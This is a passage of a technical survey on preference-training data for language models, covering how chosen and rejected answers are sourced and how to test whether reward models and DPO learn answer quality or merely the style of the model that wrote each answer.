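The two studies' results still differ on how soon improvement levels off. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from higher-quality chosen answers once their source was about as good as the trained model, while Pan and colleagues' scores kept rising. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, whereas Pan and colleagues' clearest trend comes from AlpacaEval 2 alone, and they measured quality on different scales. Both studies are compatible with first making sure that the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one, then using any remaining resources to improve the chosen answers.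 Pairing chosen answers from Qwen 72B with rejected answers from Qwen 32B failed, which shows that a strong source of chosen answers does not make up for a poor source of rejected ones.

#### Outside chosen answers over the model's own

Pan and colleagues also examined what happens when a stronger source writes the chosen answers and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. For small β, every pair has a weight close to one half, so the average gradient step is approximately

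β/2 · ( average of ∇log π(chosen) − average of ∇log π(rejected) )

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that would raise a log-probability fastest. The average over the rejected answers is zero, because the model samples them in proportion to its own probabilities:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Raising or lowering the probability of everything the model writes, in proportion to how often it writes it, has no overall effect, because the probabilities must still sum to one. This leaves SFT on the chosen answers, plus a weak pull towards the reference model.

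The experimental results match the calculation. On UltraFeedback prompts, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8. The two differed by less than one point on each of the other benchmarks. Using the model's own current answers as the rejected ones thus avoids squeezing on average, but it also removes most of the difference between DPO and SFT.

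Wang and colleagues used stored answers, so the calculation applies only to the start of their training. As the trained model changed over three passes through the data, the stored rejected answers became less typical of its output. Self-play training limits this problem by generating new rejected answers each round.

### Evidence for each kind of data

Ren and Sutherland note that on-policy versions of DPO often perform better than versions with fixed outside data. Pan and colleagues found that even a little on-policy data can help. When they replaced 10% of the data with pairs containing the model's own rejected answers, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Arithmetic improved slightly in both cases. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain, and with good chosen answers the truthfulness score fell by about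 two points. They did not test larger shares because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

How a developer selects from the model's own answers also matters. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled up to 200 answers per prompt from each of four Llama and Mistral models and scored them with a reward model. When they paired the best answer with the worst, drawing more samples did not reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse. They then compared 21 combinations of high- and low-scoring answers on AlpacaEval 2. Results were usually best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt, rather than the lowest.

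For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing this rejected answer with a chosen answer two standard deviations above the average gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation above average, the win rate was only 34.6%, presumably because the two answers were too similar in quality. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five as the rejected one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it only roughly approximates the position that worked best.

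One model wrote both answers in these experiments, yet best-over-worst pairs also gave the lowest training loss without producing the best model. A model can fit very easy pairs quickly and learn little from them, whether or not the answers come from different sources. The loss curves in Wang and colleagues' study are therefore weaker evidence of a source shortcut than they may seem.

Reusing older samples can speed up learning. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a learner that chooses among K options and trains on its own choices, weighted by reward. If the best option starts with a small probability x, a learner that resamples after every step can get stuck on mediocre options for about (1/x)^(K−1) steps, because it keeps reinforcing whatever it already does most. Resampling only every 1/x steps or so reduces this to about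 (1/x) log(1/x) steps. With three options and x = 0.01, the reduction is from roughly 10,000 steps to 460, ignoring constant factors.

This theory supports reusing a weak model's older answers, but not necessarily using other models' answers. It also covers simple choices and a method that does not lower the probability of rejected answers, so it has little bearing on squeezing in DPO.

Zhao and colleagues give a more general reason to use outside data. It can expose a model to behaviour it would rarely or never produce itself, while on-policy training corrects mistakes in situations the model gets into. If a model never solves a certain kind of problem, sampling 200 answers from it will not produce a correct one to use as the chosen answer.

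### Which to use

The trained model's own answers are suitable for teaching behaviour that it already shows some of the time, such as refusing harmful requests or solving problems of moderate difficulty. For safety training, the developer should drop pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply. The developer also has to sample and judge new answers as the model changes.

Answers from other models are useful for teaching abilities the trained model lacks, and developers can reuse them for many models without sampling again. A good approach is to introduce the ability with SFT on the best available answers, then build preference pairs from the trained model's own attempts once some of them succeed. If a developer has no reliable judge, pairs from two outside models may work well for general ability, as they did for Geng and colleagues. They are riskier for safety, where a stronger model's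 answers may be no better than a weaker one's.

Pairing a stronger model's answer with the trained model's own gives a good chosen answer and a rejected answer that the trained model actually produces. But who wrote an answer then fully predicts whether it was chosen, and the method did badly in the safety experiments when the answers weren't ranked. Developers who use it should have a judge confirm each label and should also train a comparison model with SFT on the chosen answers alone. If DPO does no better than SFT, the rejected answers aren't helping.

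Before training on outside pairs, it is also worth calculating the trained model's average log-probability per token for each rejected answer and comparing it with the average for the model's own samples. This takes one pass over the data and doesn't require generating new text. Pairs whose rejected answers score far lower than the model's own samples are the most likely to cause squeezing, so a developer can replace those first.

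## Testing whether the data and the reward model track quality or source

A developer can measure how closely labels follow authorship before training anything, and can later check whether a reward model depends on authorship. The first four tests in this table need only the dataset. The last three need a reward model, or a model trained with DPO, whose implicit reward can serve as the score.

| Test | What to do | Warning sign |
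|---|---|---|
| Win rates | Count how often each source wins, overall and against each other source | Some sources win nearly all their pairs |
| Blind prediction | Predict labels from source, length or style features alone | Accuracy close to a trained reward model's |
| Source recognition | Train a classifier to name the source from the text | High accuracy together with uneven win rates |
| Truncation | Predict labels from only the start of each answer | Little loss on prompts whose result comes late |
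| Single-source pairs | Score pairs in which one model wrote both answers | Much lower accuracy than on mixed pairs |
| Contrary pairs | Score pairs won by the source that usually loses | Accuracy below 50% |
| Rewriting | Reword an answer in another model's style and score it again | Large score changes or reversed preferences |

### Predicting labels without reading the answers

A source's overall win rate depends on which other sources it was compared with, so the count should also cover each combination of two sources. For each preference pair held back from the count, a simple predictor based on these counts picks the answer whose source more often beat the other source in the remaining data.

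*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) applied this predictor, without giving it any video, to three benchmarks in which people chose between AI-generated videos. The table compares it with nine video reward models, including VideoReward, which was trained on human preferences.

| Benchmark | Video generators | Source alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
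| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

On VideoGen-RewardBench, one generator wins 16.8% of its comparisons and another wins 80.9%. A reward model could therefore score 77% either by judging the videos themselves or by recognising which generator made them.

In a fixed pair, the source predicts every label by design, so the developer should start by testing whether length and style also predict the labels. A logistic regression on counts of characters, headings, bullets and bold phrases takes minutes to train, and Curci and colleagues used a similar classifier on formatting features. The developer should test length separately, because developers often correct for length and assume that they have dealt with style. All pairs from one prompt should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. The developer should also repeat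 the test for each kind of prompt, since opposite patterns in mathematics and conversation can cancel out when the results are combined.

The accuracy here shows how high a reward model could score without judging any individual answer, so it is a more useful baseline than 50%. High accuracy does not show that the labels are wrong, because a source may win 80% of its pairs by giving better answers.

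### Naming the source from the text

A reward model normally receives the text without its author's name, so it can use the source only if the writing reveals it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a classifier could identify the source from the text. The researchers collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

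Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. When the classifier had to distinguish two sizes of Qwen 2.5, its accuracy ranged from 63.1% (14B and 32B) to 85.5% (14B and 72B). These figures understate how well a preference learner could identify the source, because the classifier was given one answer at a time, while a preference pair contains one from each source. If the classifier's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, comparing the two answers would raise 63.1% to about 68% and 85.5% to about 93%.

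A developer who strips out formatting removes only a small part of what identifies an answer's source. When Sun and colleagues asked four open models to write in plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy in identifying the source fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Limiting answers to one short paragraph instead lowered it to 93.0%. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly changed accuracy, so word choice must carry much of the signal.

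By contrast, two samples from the same model were hard to distinguish even when the sampling method differed, with a best accuracy of 59.6%. This supports using one model for both answers when a developer wants to rule out source cues.

Being able to recognise a source helps a learner only if the sources win at different rates. If it identifies which answer came from the stronger source with probability a, and that source wins a share w of pairs, then always picking the answer it attributes to the stronger source gives

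accuracy = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w)

provided that its mistakes are unrelated to who won. With a = 0.93 and w = 0.7, the result is 67%.

### Cutting the answers short

Truncating answers shows where in an answer the label becomes predictable. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on three preference datasets after cutting every answer to its opening part. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models.

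| Share of each answer kept | Skywork pairs | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |

Training on the second half of each answer added little or nothing. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, reward models trained on only the first tenth of each answer still averaged 70.5% accuracy, against 88% with full answers. DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 24.9% with full answers and to 25.2% with only the first half of each answer.

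Accuracy on individual categories changed more than the totals did. When the Skywork answers were cut to 40%, accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning but fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat. Such large shifts in opposite directions suggest that a difference of a point or two in the totals means little.

An answer's opening might predict the label because it reflects the answer's quality or because it reveals the answer's source. Qi and colleagues give the example of a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, where the first sentence of each answer states its conclusion. A learner that reads only that sentence is judging quality. But Sun and colleagues could also identify the source from a single token about half the time, when there were four or five candidates.

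A developer can separate these explanations by choosing prompts whose answers give the result late and truncating those answers. The large model's answer to the train question opens with a friendly line and gives the arrival time at the end. If a learner can pick that answer from its opening line alone, it can't be relying on the arithmetic. The developer can also train the source classifier on the same truncated answers. If the classifier stays accurate on short openings that show no sign of correctness, the learner's remaining accuracy on the preference labels probably comes from the source.

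### Pairs from a single source

The most direct test of a trained reward model is to have it score answers that don't differ in source. These can be one model's samples on questions with an answer key, or an answer and an edited copy of it.

Li and colleagues built a test of this kind for video. Each of its 8,000 pairs contains an original video and an altered version that should be worse. In five of the eight types of pair, the same generator made both videos. One of these types reorders the original's segments, and another changes one detail in the prompt. In the other three types, a weaker generator made the altered version.

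| Reward model | Larger generator over smaller | Right detail over wrong | Original over shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 89.6% | 78.0% | 45.0% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 88.2% | 78.9% | 47.7% |
| VideoReward | 77.9% | 74.1% | 60.8% |
| People | 98% | 98% | 100% |

PickScore and UnifiedReward-Flex are very good at picking the stronger generator's output, but no better than chance at detecting events that happen in the wrong order. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in the same order as the test in the first column, so a high GenAI-Bench score may mostly reflect how well a reward model separates strong generators from weak ones.

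A reward model can also score low on single-source pairs for reasons other than reliance on the source. PickScore scores each frame separately, so it could not detect a change of order even if it ignored authorship. Its 78% on altered details shows that it can judge some qualities within one generator's output. The single-source pairs should therefore differ in the same qualities as the ordinary pairs, and by a similar amount. Otherwise the test measures difficulty as well as reliance on the source.

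A reward model can also be tested on sources missing from its training data. VideoReward was trained on comparisons involving Kling and CogVideo but not Sora or HunyuanVideo. On VBench-2.0, compared with human judgments, its scores overstated Kling's win rate by 6.3 points and CogVideo's by 12.8, and understated Sora's by 14.0 and HunyuanVideo's by 6.5. VideoReward may have learned to favor the generators it had seen, but with only four generators this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

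### Pairs won by the weaker source

In a contrary pair, the label favours the source that usually loses. A reward model that relies on source gets these pairs wrong, so scoring them separately shows a reliance that the overall score can hide.

Suppose 1,000 test pairs each have one answer from source A and one from source B, and A's answer is labelled better in 700. A reward model agrees with 76% of the labels. Always picking A would give 70%, so the reward model seems to have learned something useful. Splitting the pairs gives a different picture:

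- On the 700 pairs that A won, it agrees with 644 labels, or 92%.
- On the 300 pairs that B won, it agrees with 117, or 39%.

The reward model picks A's answer 827 times, although A won only 700. Its 39% accuracy is clearly worse than guessing, since the standard error with 300 pairs is under 3 points.

A simple model shows why the overall figure is so uninformative. Suppose the reward model's score gap is the sum of 1 point for the better answer, a bonus of s points for the answer from source A, and noise from a logistic distribution. The reward model then picks the better answer with probability σ(1 + s) when that answer comes from A and σ(1 − s) when it comes from B.

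| Bonus for source A | Pairs that A won | Pairs that B won | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 77% |
| 1.45 | 92% | 39% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 72% |

The reward models in every row are equally able to detect quality. Overall accuracy stays between 72% and 77%, while accuracy on contrary pairs falls from 73% to 12%. A developer who selected by overall accuracy would choose the reward model with a 1-point bonus for A.

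#### Mislabelled contrary pairs

Contrary pairs, in which the chosen answer comes from the model that usually writes the worse one, are more likely than others to have the wrong label. If model A usually writes the better answer, random labelling mistakes turn many A wins into apparent B wins and only a few B wins into apparent A wins.

Suppose labellers make a mistake on 10% of pairs, whichever source is better. Then A is actually better in 750 pairs, because 90% of 750 plus 10% of 250 gives the observed 700. Of the 300 apparent B wins, 75 are mistakes, so even a perfect reward model would agree with only 75% of those labels.

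The same reasoning gives the reward model's true accuracy in the example, if its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes.

| Labelling mistakes | Wrong labels among the 300 | True accuracy when A is better | True accuracy when B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92% | 39% |
| 10% | 25% | 94% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% | 96% | 82% |

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the reward model still does far worse when B is better, but if 20% are wrong, most of the apparent problem disappears. The test therefore needs an estimate of label quality. The developer can ask several people to relabel a sample of contrary pairs without showing them the sources, then repeat the test on the pairs whose labels they confirm. The developer can also have them relabel an equal number of ordinary pairs, so that both groups are treated the same way.

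### Rewriting an answer in another style

In the rewriting test, source B's model rewords an answer from source A without changing its content, and the reward model scores both versions. The developer records how much the score gap with the other answer in the pair changes and how often the preference reverses. *DynaCF* measures both after making changes that preserve meaning. A's model should also reword the answer, because any rewriting can introduce mistakes or remove useful detail. Comparing the results for the two rewrites then gives a better estimate of the effect of B's style.

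In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test for length. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each of a set of school arithmetic problems many times, then took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solutions to be wordier, which increased their average length from 171 to 477 words. The table shows how often five reward models preferred the correct solution.

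| Reward model | Original correct solution | Wordier correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, performed no better than chance until the correct solutions became longer. The other four had the opposite bias, possibly because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length. The arithmetic stayed correct throughout, so a large change in accuracy is good evidence that wording affected the score. Some of the change may be justified, since a reader might reasonably prefer a solution that isn't padded.

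A small change in the reward model's score after rewriting is harder to interpret, because the text may still resemble the first model's writing. Sun and colleagues could still identify the original source more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased the answers. Running the source classifier on the rewritten texts shows whether their apparent source has changed.

#### How strongly scores follow a model's style

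Rewriting tests one style at a time. Fein and colleagues also measured whether rewards rise with an answer's resemblance to a given model's writing. For model m, the resemblance of answer y to prompt x is

Δ(x,y) = log P_m(y|x) / bytes(y) − median over the other models of log P(y|x) / bytes(y)

Subtracting the median corrects for fluent, predictable text being likely under every model. The result is positive when the answer is more typical of m than of the others. Fein and colleagues used ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to calculate it for 4,800 answers written by 24 models, and correlated it with the scores of the five reward models. They used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

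| Reward model | Average size of the ten correlations | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.21 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.12 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.20 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.23 (Gemma-2-9B) |

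The effects are weak on average. Squaring a correlation shows roughly what share of the variation in reward rankings it corresponds to, which is 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and about 14% for the largest, 0.37. Reinforcement learning could still amplify a weak preference, because it searches for the highest-scoring answers.

Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as evidence that style contaminates the rewards, but differences in quality could explain part of them. All five reward models favour text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, and three most strongly disfavour text typical of a much weaker model, either Llama-2-7B or Qwen2.5-0.5B. If stronger models write better answers, a reward model that scored only quality would show some of this pattern. The reward models also do not simply prefer the style of the model they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's correlation with the style of its base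 model, Qwen3-0.6B, is −0.05. Recalculating the correlations among equally correct answers would show how much of the effect remains.

### The EmoPrefer audit

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined most of these tests to audit EmoPrefer, a dataset for judging descriptions of emotion. Each example has a short video and two descriptions of what a person in it seems to feel. A human annotator marked the more accurate description, and a judge has to predict that choice, supposedly by checking both descriptions against the person's face, voice and actions.

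Seven models wrote the descriptions in the main version, and each pair contained descriptions from two different models. After removing ties, Yang and colleagues had 1,625 pairs. The models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Length did not explain this range, since the wordiest model won only 63%. A classifier based on words and two-word phrases identified which model wrote a description with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

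Yang and colleagues compared predictors that knew only the length or source of each description with judges built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The scores in the table are weighted F1, not accuracy. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall for the two positions in which the preferred description can appear, and guessing does not necessarily score 50. When the researchers shuffled the source names, the source-based predictor scored 47.3.

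| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 contrary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Source | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and source | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge with video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Untrained judge with video and sound | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |
| Text judge after decorrelation | 50.5 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
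| Video judge after decorrelation | 46.2 | 45.8 | 58.4 |

A predictor that used only length and source scored 65.8, one point below a judge that had read the descriptions, watched the video and heard the sound. A judge that never saw the video did as well as one that did. On the pairs of similar length, one of these two judges was right on 38 that the other got wrong, and the reverse was true of 37. Adding more video frames made no detectable difference.

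The trained judges behaved much like the source predictor on the contrary pairs. Yang and colleagues report in their summary that trained judges sided with the usual winner on 63–80% of these pairs. Their detailed results give 80% for the text judge, 69–73% for judges that used video, and 59% for a judge trained to explain its reasoning first. That last judge scored highest of the trained judges on contrary pairs, at 41.5, but scored only 59.7 on all pairs.

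The untrained judge also picked the usual winner in 64% of contrary pairs. It was given no EmoPrefer labels, so it can't have learned from this dataset which models usually win. It may favor the same styles as the annotators, or the winning models may describe emotions better.

#### What remained after removing the source

Yang and colleagues then trained judges whose content score could not correlate with length or with the source's win rate. The text judge's score fell from 61.3 to 50.5, close to chance, and it chose the usual winner on 48% of contrary pairs. The video judge's score fell to 46.2. It had started to lean against the usual winner, choosing it on only 42% of contrary pairs, so its score of 58.4 on those pairs is not a real improvement.

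The result suggests that these judges had learned little beyond length and source, but it is weaker evidence about the dataset itself. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, if better models also write in a recognisable style, removing everything that correlates with their win rates removes real quality too. A stronger judge might also find differences that a 7-billion-parameter one misses.

Label errors complicate the results too, because only one annotator labelled each pair. The source's win rate agrees with 66% of the labels and disagrees with the other 34%. If annotators had made random mistakes on 10% of pairs, about 21% of the labels that disagree would be wrong, and a perfect judge would appear to follow the source on those pairs. The share would rise to 45% with mistakes on 20% of pairs, and to 79% with mistakes on 30%. Random mistakes alone could explain the judges' behaviour only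 if they were very common. Yang and colleagues did not measure the error rate.

An earlier version of EmoPrefer has 574 pairs on which all three annotators agreed, so its labels should be more reliable. Predictions from length alone and from source alone each scored 79.7 on it. But only two models wrote the descriptions, and just one pair had similar lengths, so we can't separate source from length or tell whether the better model simply won more often.

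For future versions, Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the winners within each combination of sources, reporting results for contrary pairs separately, matching lengths, and using several annotators.

### What RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 control for

Developers don't have to build every test themselves, because public test sets exist, but these sets control for different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original RewardBench gets its rejected answers from smaller models, RM-Bench creates them by introducing errors, and RewardBench 2 selects answers that people or models scored low.

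A reward model can therefore score higher on the original RewardBench by recognizing and preferring text that looks like a larger model's. The truncation results relied on this benchmark, so they share this limitation.

RM-Bench is designed to test whether a reward model can detect a small error when the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. Each prompt has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the hardest, the correct answer has the plainer style, such as a one-line "17:25" against a bulleted solution that ends in 17:15. A reward model that relies on bullets or length does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. The test covers only visible style, so a reward model could pass it and still favour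 one model's vocabulary.

RewardBench 2 mainly controls for familiar prompts and lucky guesses. It uses new prompts, and the reward model usually has to pick one good answer from four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Its answers come from many models, but it does not match good and bad answers for style, and some sources may still supply the good answer more often than others.

A high score on RewardBench 2 does not guarantee that a reward model's scores are independent of style. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues studied ranged from 26.4% for DeBERTa to 89.4% for Skywork-Llama-8B on the benchmark, yet those two models had almost the same average correlation with model style, at 0.10 and 0.11. RM-Bench is more useful for finding a formatting or length bias, while RewardBench 2 is better for comparing general ability, ideally with its results broken down by source.

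### A dataset with little sign of a style shortcut

Personalized RewardBench tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each of its 2,830 pairs, with instructions to address a list of things the user cared about in the chosen answer and avoid them in the rejected one. Using two prompts can have the same effect as using two models, so Ma and colleagues checked whether the instructions had left a recognisable style in the answers.

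The first test compared the wording of the two answers in each pair, which shared about 40% of their words by ROUGE-1, a standard overlap measure. Chosen answers overlapped with the user's list 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as rejected ones, which is expected if the real difference is in content.

They then trained two style classifiers and tested them on users held out of training. One used only the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used length, sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation. Across three subject areas, their accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 65.0%, far below the near-perfect source recognition in EmoPrefer.

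Finally, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reworded every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by −2.1 to +0.8 points, within the margin of error. Their preferences evidently did not depend on Gemini's exact phrasing.

The style classifier's 65% accuracy is well above chance, so Ma and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the dataset has no stylistic shortcut that a reward model could exploit. The six reward models scored only 59.5% to 68.0% on the original answers in the same test, so a style classifier would have been competitive with them. Human raters also rated the chosen answers slightly higher for general helpfulness, by 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 5, so a reward model could also succeed by preferring the more helpful answer, without knowing the user.

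Style alone probably cannot give a reward model high accuracy on this dataset. Gemini 3 Flash reached 98–99% when given the user's list, which shows that content distinguishes the answers much more reliably than style does. To check whether a reward model that scores near 65% relies on style, a developer could measure its accuracy on the pairs that the style classifiers get wrong.

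## Reducing the influence of the source

If the chosen and rejected labels correlate with which model wrote each answer, a developer can correct this at several stages, from pairing the answers to combining finished models. The early corrections are the easiest to check, because the developer can count how often each model's answers are chosen without training anything.

### Balancing the winners

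Suppose model A's answer beats model B's in 800 of 1,000 pairs. A developer can balance the wins by keeping all 200 pairs that B won and a random 200 of those that A won. Guessing the winner from authorship is then right half the time, but only 400 pairs remain. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 pairs and multiplies the loss by 0.625 on each A win and by 2.5 on each B win, so that each group counts as 500 pairs. Uneven weights make training noisier, and by a standard formula the reweighted set is equivalent to about 640 equally weighted pairs.

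The developer should balance how often each model's answer is chosen within each combination of two models and each kind of prompt, because opposite imbalances can cancel out in the totals. A pool of 17 models, like UltraFeedback's, has 136 combinations, so some groups will be very small. A fixed pair of a stronger and a weaker model can't be balanced until a judge finds prompts on which the weaker model did better.

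Balancing the pairs so that models A and B each win half also removes evidence of real differences in their average quality. If A always explains its working and B never does, the answer with working wins exactly half of the balanced pairs. A reward model that detects only this feature learns no preference for it, even if the explanations are why A usually won before balancing.

A reward model that can judge the rest of the answer may even learn to penalise A. Suppose the original labels depended only on quality, and take 100 pairs in which the two answers are equally good. A wins about 50 of them. Balancing keeps a quarter of A's wins and all of B's, so A now wins only about 20% of the remaining pairs. To fit these labels, the reward model has to subtract log 4, or 1.39, from the score of any answer that looks like A's. Reweighting has the same effect. Balancing therefore makes sense when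 the original labels favour A's style more than it deserves, but it biases the reward model against A if those labels were fair.

Balancing also raises the share of wrong labels. If labellers get 10% of pairs wrong, whichever model wrote the better answer, then about 88 of B's 200 wins are mistakes, and balancing raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 23%. Rechecking those 200 pairs first takes little work. All these problems shrink when the two models are closely matched. With 550 wins to 450, balancing discards only a tenth of the pairs and the unwanted penalty is 0.20, so it is better to pair models of similar ability and then balance the small difference in wins that remains.

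Yang and colleagues recommend balancing future versions of EmoPrefer by source. However, *ODIN* (2024), a study of reward models that favour long answers, reports that earlier attempts to reduce this preference by changing the training data, including balancing it by length, either lowered accuracy or left a clear correlation with length.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

Another approach is to keep the labels but make the two texts harder to tell apart. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, tried this on models that describe images and often mention things that aren't there. After a model described an image, GPT-4 used human annotations of the image to correct errors in the description. The corrected version became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. Only the chosen answers then contained GPT-4's wording, so GPT-4 also rewrote both.

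The researchers trained MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, with and without this last step. The table shows what percentage of the two-word sequences in its descriptions were distinct. A low percentage means that the model repeated itself often. Before training, it was 91.7%.

| β | Original wording | Both answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.9% | 83.5% |
| 0.3 | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 87.8% |
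| 1.0 | 85.3% | 89.1% |

Rewriting mattered most at small β, where DPO can most exaggerate a difference between sources. However, this experiment measures repetition, not accuracy. With the full method, the share of MiniGPT-4's sentences containing a hallucination fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which objects were present rose from 51% to 86%, but it had previously answered yes 99% of the time, so much of that gain came from learning to answer no.

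The rewriting model can also add its own cues. In one example that Zhao and colleagues print in full, a description of a picture of skiers, GPT-4's three rewrites of the faulty version have 83 to 97 words, and its three rewrites of the corrected version have 38 to 49. The faulty rewrites also end with a sentence about excitement and adventure, which the corrected ones lack. If other pairs are similar, a learner could pick the chosen answer because it is shorter. GPT-4 had also marked the trees and the sky as hallucinations only because the annotations didn't mention them, so some rejected answers were probably true.

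Rewriting takes at least two extra model calls per pair, and it may not hide the original source. Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the model that wrote the original more than 90% of the time after another model rephrased the text. Rewriting also moves the rejected answer away from the trained model's wording, which can increase squeezing.

In later work on image descriptions, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) keeps the second writer but weights each sentence by how severe GPT-4V rates its hallucinations, so that training doesn't treat every change of wording alike. *HII-DPO* (2026) has the model being trained write both answers and looks for pairs that are identical up to one sentence, where one version names an object that an image detector can't find. This avoids the second writer's habits, but it works only for mistakes that the model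 makes some of the time and that a program can detect.

### Editing only what should differ

A developer can have a stronger model improve the trained model's answer while changing as little as possible, instead of rewriting both answers. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this method CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 Turbo revise each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. They used the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

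For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also answered the same prompts from scratch, and the researchers labeled those answers as chosen and Llama's as rejected. In both datasets a stronger model writes every chosen answer, so authorship predicts every label. The two answers in a pair were more alike in CLAIR, where they shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo started from scratch. Two samples from Llama shared 39%, so CLAIR's edits were not minimal.

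D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama for 18 passes over each dataset and tested it after every pass on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in score, in points. APO-zero is a loss they designed for cases where the chosen answers are better than the model's own:

loss = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected))

Here r is the implicit reward from DPO. APO-zero pushes the chosen answer's probability up from its starting point and the rejected answer's down, whereas DPO rewards only a wider gap between the two.

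| Chosen over rejected | DPO, June test | DPO, August test | APO-zero, June test | APO-zero, August test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's edit over Llama's answer | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer over Llama's | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |
| Two Llama answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |

Edited answers did far better than fresh ones with either loss. The fresh answers did damage because they were contrasted with Llama's, not because they were poor, since SFT on them raised the scores by 0.5 and 2.7 points. This is some of the best evidence that an uncontrolled difference between sources can harm preference training, although training for 18 passes is unusually long and would exaggerate the problem.

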